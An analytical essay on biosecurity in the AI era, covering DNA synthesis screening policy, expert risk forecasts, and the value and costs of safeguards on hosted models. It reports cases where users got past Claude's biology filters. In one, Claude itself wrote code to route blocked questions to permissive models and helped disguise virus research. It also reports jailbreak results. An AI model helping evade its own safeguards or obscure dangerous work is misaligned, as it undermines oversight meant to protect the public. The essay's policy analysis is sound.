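RAND argues that different attackers call for different defences. According to the summary in Homeland Security News Wire's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era*, checkpoints on information or materials might stop individuals with few resources. States and other well-resourced groups might get past them, so defenders have to persuade these groups that an attack would cost too much or achieve too little.

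The claim about states is plausible, because a government has a population and territory to lose. Deterrence is less promising against a well-funded group that wants a catastrophe or whose members expect to die. A rapid response to outbreaks would still be useful against such a group, since it would reduce deaths even if it deterred no one.

Against individuals, the information checkpoint is weak wherever an altered open-weight model is nearly as good as a restricted one. Guerra herself doubts whether developers will ever make safeguards that withstand tampering, and adds that people can also get around the safeguards on hosted models. The materials checkpoint applies regardless of where the attacker learned what to do. But both checkpoints have difficulty stopping a trained person with a laboratory job, because they have to let legitimate scientists through.

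RAND wants a shared system for collecting warning signs, to help detect people who get past the safeguards. A person preparing an attack might question several AI models and approach several suppliers, and each company would see only one ambiguous request. Someone who could see all the requests together might recognise a pattern, but no single company can bring them together.

Such a system would produce many false alarms. If it monitored a million legitimate users and ten attackers, and flagged 1% of the legitimate users and 90% of the attackers, it would produce about 10,000 false alarms and nine real ones. Investigators could narrow down the alarms, for instance by combining several kinds of evidence, but they would need staff, legal authority and access to the records of many innocent scientists.

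RAND acknowledges that some measures will take years to build and several will be ineffective if the United States acts alone. It recommends starting before the danger is undeniable, which is reasonable given those lead times. It says less about which of the nine to strengthen first.

### What forecasters expect from safeguards and screening

Williams and colleagues tried to estimate the combined effect of model safeguards and checks on DNA orders in a 2025 survey for the Forecasting Research Institute. They asked 46 experts in biology or biosecurity and 22 superforecasters for the chance that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, deliberately or by accident.

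The median expert estimated the annual risk at 0.3%. That rose to 1.5% on the assumption that AI could match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, and several other hypothetical abilities raised it by similar amounts. The superforecasters gave similar answers. Because the estimates cover only epidemics that would kill more than 100,000 people, an increase of 1.2 percentage points means at least 1,200 more expected deaths a year.

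Williams and colleagues then asked experts to suppose that AI had enabled half of non-experts to make a particular virus. The median expert put the yearly risk in that case at 1.25%. They also asked about two protections. One was a requirement for developers to keep the weights of frontier models closed, combined with measures against jailbreaking (persuading a hosted model to ignore its safeguards). The other was a legal requirement in major economies for DNA makers to check orders and customers. With both in place, the median estimate fell to 0.4%, which would remove about 90% of the risk that AI had added.

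This is encouraging, but the 0.4% figure cannot show what model safeguards would achieve by themselves. Suppose safeguards alone would remove 30% of the added risk and DNA checks alone would remove 85%. If the two worked independently, about a tenth of the added risk would remain, which gives a yearly risk of 0.4%. Swapping the two percentages gives the same combined result, but safeguards alone would then leave the yearly risk at about 0.4% instead of nearly 1%.

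The question also assumed safeguards much stronger than refusal training, including closed weights, which would prevent anyone from publishing an altered copy of a frontier model. The forecast therefore doesn't support the idea that refusals on an open-weight model would have a similar effect. It also doesn't describe the present, since anyone can already download models that are more capable in general than the best hosted models of early 2025.

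Most participants thought AI would not match the virologists until after 2030, but Williams and colleagues found that OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025. If the experts had meant their conditional forecasts literally, their estimates should then have risen to about 1.5%. Yet the panel that Parry and colleagues surveyed later gave a median of 0.3%, even though the survey question covered more events, including outbreaks that did $1 trillion in damage.

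The two surveys asked different people, which may explain some of the gap. Experts may also have pictured an AI system with a very high test score as far more useful in a laboratory than o3 turned out to be. If so, the 1.5% is better read as a forecast about the system they pictured than as an estimate of today's risk.

### What the law asks of DNA makers

In synthesis screening, DNA and RNA makers check what people order and who is ordering it. Scientists who need a stretch of DNA usually submit its sequence to a specialist company and buy it from them. The company compares the sequence with known dangerous ones. If it finds a match, it looks into the customer and the purpose before deciding whether to fill the order.

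Companies developed the first screening software in the mid-2000s, and the US government issued voluntary guidance in 2010, according to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026). In 2024 the government required federally funded researchers to use suppliers that screen orders. President Trump ordered a replacement for those rules in May 2025, and the White House published it on November 5, 2026, about 15 months after his deadline.

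NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains the policy, which takes full effect in October 2027. Anyone who receives federal money for the life sciences must buy from certified suppliers. To qualify, a supplier must screen all but very short orders with software verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government laboratory. It must also check customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA in the buyer's own laboratory. They must not run any job that a verified screening system has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use.

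A laboratory that breaks the rules can lose its federal funding immediately and be barred from receiving more for up to five years. But this penalty doesn't affect buyers who take no federal money. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* cites an estimate that about 25% of US research on human pathogens receives no federal funding. Suppliers that serve only private customers may ignore the policy, and a later administration could change it. NIST's part of the work also depends on its budget.

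Two bills in Congress, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, could close the gap by requiring screening across the whole market. The Senate bill, from Republican Tom Cotton and Democrat Amy Klobuchar, would also introduce audits and tests in which officials try to get past the screening, according to AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*. California is considering its own law.

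*Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) describes the British screening rules, published in October 2024, as thorough but voluntary guidance. The European Union may have the strictest regime of the three. A proposal from December 2025 would require every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA in the EU to screen, with fines of up to 5% of worldwide annual revenue. Mehta and Hopkins expect the EU to adopt it in 2027.

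Much of the world has no screening rules. Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026), in *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening*, report that only a small fraction of the more than 700 known suppliers have screening that outsiders can identify. The share of orders screened is probably much higher, because most large suppliers screen voluntarily. American rules can also apply to foreign suppliers. US customers buy 30% to 40% of the world's synthetic DNA, and Mehta and Hopkins think rules for everyone who sells to them might cover about half of all orders.

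A DNA supplier that does not screen orders undermines those that do, much as an unrestricted AI model undermines the restrictions on similar models. Monrad and colleagues therefore want more than 80% of suppliers to be screening by 2030, with 90% able to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. They also want companies and governments not to disclose which suppliers might let a dangerous order through.

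If the industry met both targets, and nine in ten of the companies that screen did it well, a buyer who chose a company at random would have a 72% chance of having the order screened effectively. That leaves a large gap in protection if a refused buyer can simply try another company. But if companies report suspicious orders, each further attempt raises the risk of discovery. After the buyer had approached three companies at random, there would be about a 98% chance that at least one had flagged the order, assuming their results were independent. Reporting can therefore add more protection than another small improvement in the screening software, provided that somebody investigates the reports.

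### Screening or model restrictions?

Some people conclude that the next dollar or hour of work should go into screening and other physical controls, because model restrictions are easy to get around. Screening's main advantage is that it applies to people wherever they got their knowledge. It can stop someone who used an altered open-weight model, and may stop a trained biologist who never needed a model. In the invented example at the start of this section, introducing DNA checks alone prevents 0.8 successes a year, about twice as many as the safeguard alone, as long as the model doesn't help people get past the checks.

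If people can use the model to evade screening completely, introducing screening alone prevents nothing. The case for screening therefore depends on whether it can keep up with AI. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Jason Gammack, an executive at a synthetic DNA company, explains that most systems look for similarity to known threats, while AI can increasingly design sequences that resemble nothing in the databases. Monrad and colleagues are optimistic about newer screening methods, but they accept that screening may become less robust than they had hoped, in which case they say they would move their effort elsewhere.

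Doubts about DNA screening are not always a reason to restrict text models. If an attacker's designs come from open biological models, money would be better spent on improving the screening software than on restricting text models, unless the attacker needs a hosted AI agent to operate the biological models.

Screening also covers only one way of obtaining biological material. Sentinel Bio will look at others in a new programme, including companies that do laboratory work for hire. Each new control will burden ordinary research. Gammack says that screening is expensive, delays some orders and sometimes forces a company to turn away business, while a rival that doesn't screen may win the sale. Mehta and Hopkins add that complicated rules could favour large suppliers over small ones.

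Support for compulsory screening is unusually broad. The chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, as well as leaders of American DNA makers, signed an open letter described in FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). AI companies would bear little of the cost of screening, and DNA makers that already screen would benefit from a law that made their competitors do the same. Still, industries rarely ask for rules that they would have to pay to follow, and this kind of agreement makes a law easier to pass.

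Expert groups have mostly recommended both model safeguards and controls outside the model. *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development* (2026) highlights removing dangerous information from models, using filters for biological AI tools, and better enforcing existing controls on materials and equipment. In the Atlantic Council's *AI is the next major biodefense tech priority*, the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense calls for model safeguards and for screening that adapts to new threats. These recommendations are sensible, but they do not establish where limited extra effort would achieve the most.

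Extending DNA screening to private buyers looks like a better use of Congress's time than new rules on chatbots' refusals, because the gap is known, two bills are already drafted and the industry wants the law. Safety engineers at AI companies would contribute little by leaving their work to lobby for it. They could instead concentrate on preventing their models from helping people evade screening, since safeguards against that kind of help are most valuable when the other barriers are strong.

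A charitable funder has more freedom to look for neglected work. Monrad and colleagues consider securing benchtop synthesisers necessary for their 2030 goals, but they know of nobody who works on it full-time. One capable person might achieve more there than in a large safety team at an AI company.

The American policy will not be fully in force until October 2027, and the European law will take at least as long to have an effect. Until then, the physical barrier is weaker, so a model safeguard that still keeps novices from getting help prevents more attacks than it would once screening was in place, unless the model could help people get past the screening.

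## What safeguards on hosted models still achieve

Safeguards on hosted models are still useful, even though anyone can download a capable open-weight model with its refusals already removed. The best hosted models are still somewhat better than open-weight ones, some attackers probably don't switch to an open-weight model after a refusal, and a host can see what its users are trying to do.

### What a four-month delay is worth

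A safeguard on a leading hosted model restricts access to abilities that open-weight models don't have yet. That protection lasts until an open-weight model catches up, which has recently taken about four months on tests of general ability. The gap was also short in earlier years. Adler (2025) points out in *Are We Ready for a 'DeepSeek for Bioweapons'?* that DeepSeek's January 2025 release came only four months after OpenAI previewed o1, which used a new approach to reasoning.

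In the 2025 survey by Williams and colleagues, an AI system as good as a team of top virologists raised the median expert's estimate of the yearly risk of a very deadly human-caused epidemic by 1.2 percentage points. Suppose that a new hosted model adds that much risk when anyone can use it freely, that a safeguard blocks the dangerous help completely, and that an open-weight model offers the same help four months later. The safeguard then avoids:

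1.2 points a year × 4/12 of a year = 0.4 points

The delay has a one-off benefit, equal to removing a 1 in 250 chance of an epidemic. Such an epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people, so the delay prevents at least 400 deaths on average. The benefit shrinks if the safeguard fails against some attackers and grows if open-weight models take longer to catch up.

| Delay | Safeguard holds for everyone | For half of attackers | For a tenth |
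|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 0.40 points | 0.20 points | 0.04 points |
| 8 months | 0.80 points | 0.40 points | 0.08 points |
| 12 months | 1.20 points | 0.60 points | 0.12 points |

These figures are probably too high. They are calculated as if open-weight models added no risk until they caught up, but a model four months behind may already give much of the same help. If it gave half, every figure in the table would halve. They are also calculated as if an attack that doesn't happen during the delay never happens. A patient attacker can wait four months, and patient people are the most likely to get through the laboratory work.

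On the other hand, the gain repeats if hosted models keep improving. Suppose each year's models add another 1.2 points of yearly risk, and open-weight models always follow four months behind. The yearly risk would then stay 0.4 points lower than without safeguards, although it would rise just as fast.

An anonymous biologist who opposes tighter limits on AI in biology wrote in *Anthropic, please don't ruin bio for everyone* that, because of Chinese models, regulation would delay access to the newest capabilities by less than a year. That may be right, but a delay of most of a year would matter a lot if the expert forecasts are roughly right.

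### Using the time

Four months is too short to build most defences. Amodei expects defences against weaponised viruses to take years, and the new American rules on DNA screening will take full effect almost two and a half years after President Trump ordered them.

A short delay can still help while another defence is still being put in place. Suppose a hosted model with a dangerous new ability comes out in January 2027, an open-weight model matches it in May, and the screening rules take full effect in October. If the hosted model's safeguard holds, attackers have the new ability for five months before the rules take full effect, instead of nine.

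Four months is also long enough for some useful work. Biologists can test what the new model does, screening companies can update their software, and developers of open-weight models can decide what to filter out of their next training run. Adler describes the announcement of a powerful model as a leading indicator that many similar ones are close behind. A hosted release therefore gives governments some warning of what the public will soon be able to download, though the warning is of little use if nobody acts on it.

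Developers can shorten the delay by training their own models on a hosted model's answers, a practice called distillation. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) accuses seven Chinese AI developers of covertly distilling Claude. It attributes the largest campaign to operators linked to Alibaba and counts more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026. Anthropic also says its own research found that distillation can give a model dangerous abilities in biology even when the copied answers contain little biology. If so, a filter that blocks only biology questions does not stop a competitor from copying the reasoning that makes a model useful for biology.

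Anthropic competes with these companies, and outsiders can't easily check its figures. But it says it saw no such attempts against Mythos 5, which the public cannot use. Limiting who can use a model may therefore lengthen the time open-weight models take to catch up, as well as keep attackers out.

### People who do not switch

The arithmetic so far applies to attackers who use the best fallback available. Others may not know about it, may be unable to run it, or may give up.

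In the earlier invented example, a safeguard that held against 50 attackers prevented 0.1 successes a year, because their fallback gave them a 0.8% chance of success instead of 1.0%. Suppose this fallback is an altered open-weight model, but 15 of the 50 never switch to it and rely on the internet, which gives them a 0.2% chance. The safeguard then prevents 0.07 successes a year among the 35 who switch and 0.12 among the 15 who don't, so the smaller group accounts for most of the total of 0.19.

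That example overstates the safeguard's benefit, because people who give up after a refusal probably had less chance of success to begin with. If the 15 each had a 0.2% chance with the model and almost none without it, the safeguard would prevent 0.03 successes among them on average.

Research on terrorism gives some reason to expect many attackers to use whatever is easiest. *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats* argues that terrorists have historically preferred cheap, accessible and reliable technology to sophisticated innovations. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, expects terrorist organisations to rely overwhelmingly on commercial models, open-source tools and other widely available products, and to use them as opportunities arise.

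Known cases fit this pattern. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) describes how the man who set fire to a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas used ChatGPT to help plan the attack. ChatGPT is a commercial service, so its provider could keep a record of his questions. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) cites a survey of violent incidents and foiled plots in 2025 in which people used AI for planning. The survey found limited evidence that AI had improved the results. The paper also cites a study of why terrorists have adopted AI relatively slowly.

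None of this evidence shows what attackers do after a refusal, because the chatbots may have answered them. CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, tested ten chatbots by posing as people planning violence. Eight helped in more than half of their responses. The questions were about targets and ordinary weapons, and developers usually guard biology more closely. But the test suggests that someone who is refused may only need to try another popular chatbot.

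Attackers who prefer cheap and easy tools could also turn to open-weight models, especially if someone offered an altered one as an ordinary app. CBS News found more than 8,000 models on one popular website under a common label for models with their refusals removed. Most are probably small or of poor quality, but such models are clearly available.

Broekaert and Clarke, who study terrorists' use of AI, argue that tools that make planning easier are especially useful to decentralised movements and to the people they inspire to act alone. If they are right, a refusal also matters most to these attackers because it makes planning somewhat harder again, whereas an organised group could assign one member to find a better model.

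No AI-assisted biological attack has happened that could show how attackers choose. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee and colleagues, 2026) therefore makes nine predictions about how the first major cyber, biological or chemical attack of this kind might happen, which researchers can test if one occurs. For now, the most direct evidence about what people do when a model refuses to help with biology is about working scientists.

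### Five cases at Anthropic

In September 2026 Anthropic described five cases of people using Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. It believed no private company had published such evidence before. It did not name the scientists, their institutions or their countries.

| Subject of the research | What the user wanted from Claude | What the filters did |
|---|---|---|
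| Making a mosquito-borne virus more harmful | Help with a grant application | Blocked the requests |
| How bird flu adapts to mammals | Help with planning, data analysis and writing over several weeks | Kept the work off the stronger models |
| The virus family that includes smallpox | A complete grant application, which took about an hour | Let it through |
| Animal venoms | A catalogue of toxins and a system for designing new ones | Let most of it through |
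| Redesigned toxins | Help with computer design and progress reports | Let most of it through |

The first case led to the largest investigation. The grant application appeared to come from civilian researchers, but the work was to take place at a military research institute. Anthropic traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to AI models in countries where the company doesn't offer Claude. Anthropic banned the accounts and told the authorities and other AI companies. The platform's operator regained access within days.

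The operator then changed the platform to send biology questions to more permissive models from other companies. Claude wrote much of the code because the operator presented the task as a way to reduce excessive refusals. Claude also later helped edit documents about the virus research, which described the changes to the virus in more innocent terms. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, notes that Anthropic did not name the other model or say whether it answered.

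The bird flu researcher, by contrast, switched to Claude Sonnet 4, one of Anthropic's weakest models, when the filters blocked the work on its better ones. After Anthropic retired Sonnet 4, the researcher moved to Haiku 4.5, another weak Claude model. Anthropic judged that these models gave mostly clerical help, much less than a stronger one would have given.

One user had built an automatic way around the refusals, while the other apparently accepted worse help from the same company. Anthropic could not see whether the bird flu researcher was also using other models. But the case is some evidence that people do not always switch to the best available alternative, even when they have scientific training and have already made some effort to hide their location.

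### What the cases establish

Anthropic claims that institutions linked to certain governments are doing research with both peaceful and military uses, and that they routinely get around its restrictions to use Claude for it. The company does not claim that any of the scientists intended harm, or present the cases as evidence that Claude is bringing a biological attack closer.

Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, told Gounder that it was impossible to determine from the cases whether the scientists were even linked to a weapons programme. The pathogens cause disease in various parts of the world, so studying them is not suspicious on its own. Military institutes, including some in the United States, also do defensive research. The scientists may have hidden their identities because the work was secret, or because they wanted the best tools for their careers.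 To tell these explanations apart, Koblentz would want to know about the scientists' publications and funding, and whether their country has an active weapons programme.

Another expert, who spoke to Gounder anonymously, thought the cases could be explained by legitimate researchers getting round a regional block to use the same tools as their American and European colleagues. A 30-day search of accounts linked to what Anthropic calls "adversarial state institutions" found about 35 research efforts, most of them civilian science.

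The cases show that a host can notice patterns that no single question would reveal. Anthropic connected accounts, institutions and documents, and could then share what it found. In the fifth case, the researcher asked Claude to keep descriptions vague in progress reports for a national research programme, a request that an outside inspector might never have seen.

Detection protects people only if someone acts on it. In the first case, banning an account did little to stop the platform. Reporting a lone novice to the police could end the attempt, but all five cases involved working scientists.

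Refusals can also make detection harder. After the operator in the first case changed the platform, it ran a test that failed if a forbidden question reached Claude, so Anthropic would have seen fewer of the questions it most wanted to see. Suppose ten attackers use a hosted model and the provider identifies three of them in time. If stricter refusals drive six of the ten to unmonitored models, the same detection rate will catch only about one of the remaining four. The stricter refusals are still worthwhile if the six get much worse help elsewhere, but if the alternatives are nearly as good, the provider has mainly made those six harder to find.

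A provider could block the most dangerous help and monitor borderline work more closely instead of refusing all of it, but it should not answer dangerous questions just to keep an attacker talking. Monitoring requires records, and some business customers have arrangements under which the provider keeps none. Anthropic now says it must keep some data to offer help with advanced biology safely, but hospitals and drug companies often have good reasons to want none kept.

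### How well the safeguards hold

The value of the delay depends on whether the safeguards keep attackers from the newest abilities. People can sometimes jailbreak a model that has only refusal training, so in mid-2025 Anthropic added filters for material related to biological weapons.

The first version of these filters, introduced with Claude Opus 4, covered only a small part of biology. Anthropic described them as "narrowly focused" on certain tasks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They were meant mainly to keep novices from recreating known weapons. This is why they barely interfered with the toxin research in the fourth and fifth cases, which they were not designed to block. Anthropic has since put broader restrictions on newer models, most notably Claude Fable 5.

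Anthropic concludes from the first two cases that its filters work robustly on the subjects they cover. The evidence is encouraging but one-sided, because it comes from people Anthropic caught. Anyone who got past the filters unnoticed would not appear in its account.

*Five Things* (2026), a biodefence newsletter, reports that government testers at UK AISI demonstrated a substantial jailbreak of an Anthropic model in June 2026. The testers said they were making progress towards a universal jailbreak, a single method that defeats a model's safeguards across many kinds of request. Their success does not mean that the safeguards fail against most people, who lack the testers' skills. But a novice can use a method that an expert has found, just as a novice can download a model that somebody else has altered.

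A host can repair its model's safeguards after a jailbreak, whereas safeguards removed from a copy of an open-weight model stay removed. If somebody published a new jailbreak every three months and the host took two weeks to fix each one, a working jailbreak would be available about 15% of the time. Someone with a single question could wait for the next jailbreak, but a novice who needed advice through months of failed experiments would keep losing access.

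Hosts also leave gaps in their safeguards by mistake or for convenience. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026) describes Anthropic's disclosure that its biological weapons filters were off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months, or about 400,000 a day. This was probably much less dangerous than switching off the filters for everyone, because contractors are easier to identify than the public. But users with this access did not need to defeat any safeguard, and a test of the public version would not have found the gap.

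Safeguards also differ between companies, and the four-month calculation applies only if every company with a comparable hosted model protects it. If one doesn't, the delay ends when that company releases its model.

### What the safeguards cost

The filters cost a company relatively little to run. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that they made up close to 5% of the total cost of running some of Anthropic's models, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Warns of A.I.'s Direst Risks* (2026).

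The burden on users is harder to measure. The anonymous biologist complains that Claude Fable 5's restrictions affected ordinary health questions and coursework, and argues that imagined disasters don't justify the restrictions without data. One critic's experience doesn't show how often the model refuses harmless requests. The complaint is still reasonable, because nearly everyone who asks an AI model about viruses has a legitimate reason. A filter that wrongly blocks only a small share of these people could easily block far more scientists and students than attackers.

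Refusals can hinder defenders too, as Hugging Face's investigators found when hosted models blocked their work. Biologists who study a new outbreak or test a vaccine could have the same problem, since they need to know how a pathogen causes disease.

The most valuable uses are often the hardest to separate from the dangerous ones. In August 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had designed proteins that bind to 14 targets, an important step in developing drugs. Axios reports that the company does not make protein design and other research biology generally available in its most capable model. Many scientists therefore cannot use that model to look for treatments.

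A safeguard that prevents little harm can still be worth having if it costs little to run and does little harm itself. For example, if a filter saved an average of ten lives a year and cost $50 million a year to run, it would cost $5 million per life saved, a price that rich countries often accept for safety rules. But if its refusals also slowed medical research that would have saved 15 lives a year, the filter would do more harm than good even if it were free to run.

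Nobody has reliable figures for either number. The ten lives would depend on the tiny chance of a terrible epidemic, which researchers can only estimate. The 15 would depend on experiments that started late or never started, and developers can't tell from their records of blocked requests which projects people gave up. Developers get blamed for an attack but rarely for a treatment that arrives a year late, so they may be too cautious about biology.

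A narrow filter is easier to defend because it can block detailed help with known weapons while leaving most medicine and basic research alone. Extending it to a whole field makes sense only if the extra protection justifies the lost research, and it often won't if a similar open-weight model is available.

### Managed access in practice

Managed access could reduce the harm from blocking research by treating users differently. In the invented example, if vetted scientists can do nine-tenths of the research that the filter would have blocked, the number of lives lost falls from 15 a year to 1.5. Even if some attackers get through the vetting and the filter saves only five lives instead of ten, it again does more good than harm.

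Guerra told RAND that the goal is "managed access and not blanket prohibitions". She wants developers to define precisely who counts as a legitimate user and then give those people the most powerful tools and data they need. In her view, safeguards will work only if they remain useful for beneficial research.

Anthropic came to a similar conclusion from the toxin cases. A filter works from the words of a request, and a scientist designing a painkiller may ask for the same thing as a scientist designing a poison. The company now thinks the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological abilities is through programmes for trusted users, with checks on accounts and institutions. Filters would still restrict access to the most dangerous material.

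The five cases also show how hard those checks would be. All of the users were working scientists, and some had credible institutions behind them, so requiring proof of a job in biology would not have kept them out. Anthropic had already excluded them because of where they were. If trusted access continues to depend heavily on nationality, it will exclude many people doing useful medical research, and some of them will try to get around it. Investigators will then find it harder to tell an ambitious scientist from someone working on a weapon, because both will be hiding.

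A provider also has to know who is using an approved account. In the third case, one account was serving more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. Checking an applicant once would not reveal this. The provider would have to keep watching for unusual use and be willing to withdraw access, which again means keeping records of what scientists ask.

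Vetting takes time, so managed access will work best for a limited set of abilities that are dangerous and hard to get elsewhere. If an open-weight model already does something well, a lengthy application mostly burdens honest users, because people with bad intentions can use the open-weight model instead.
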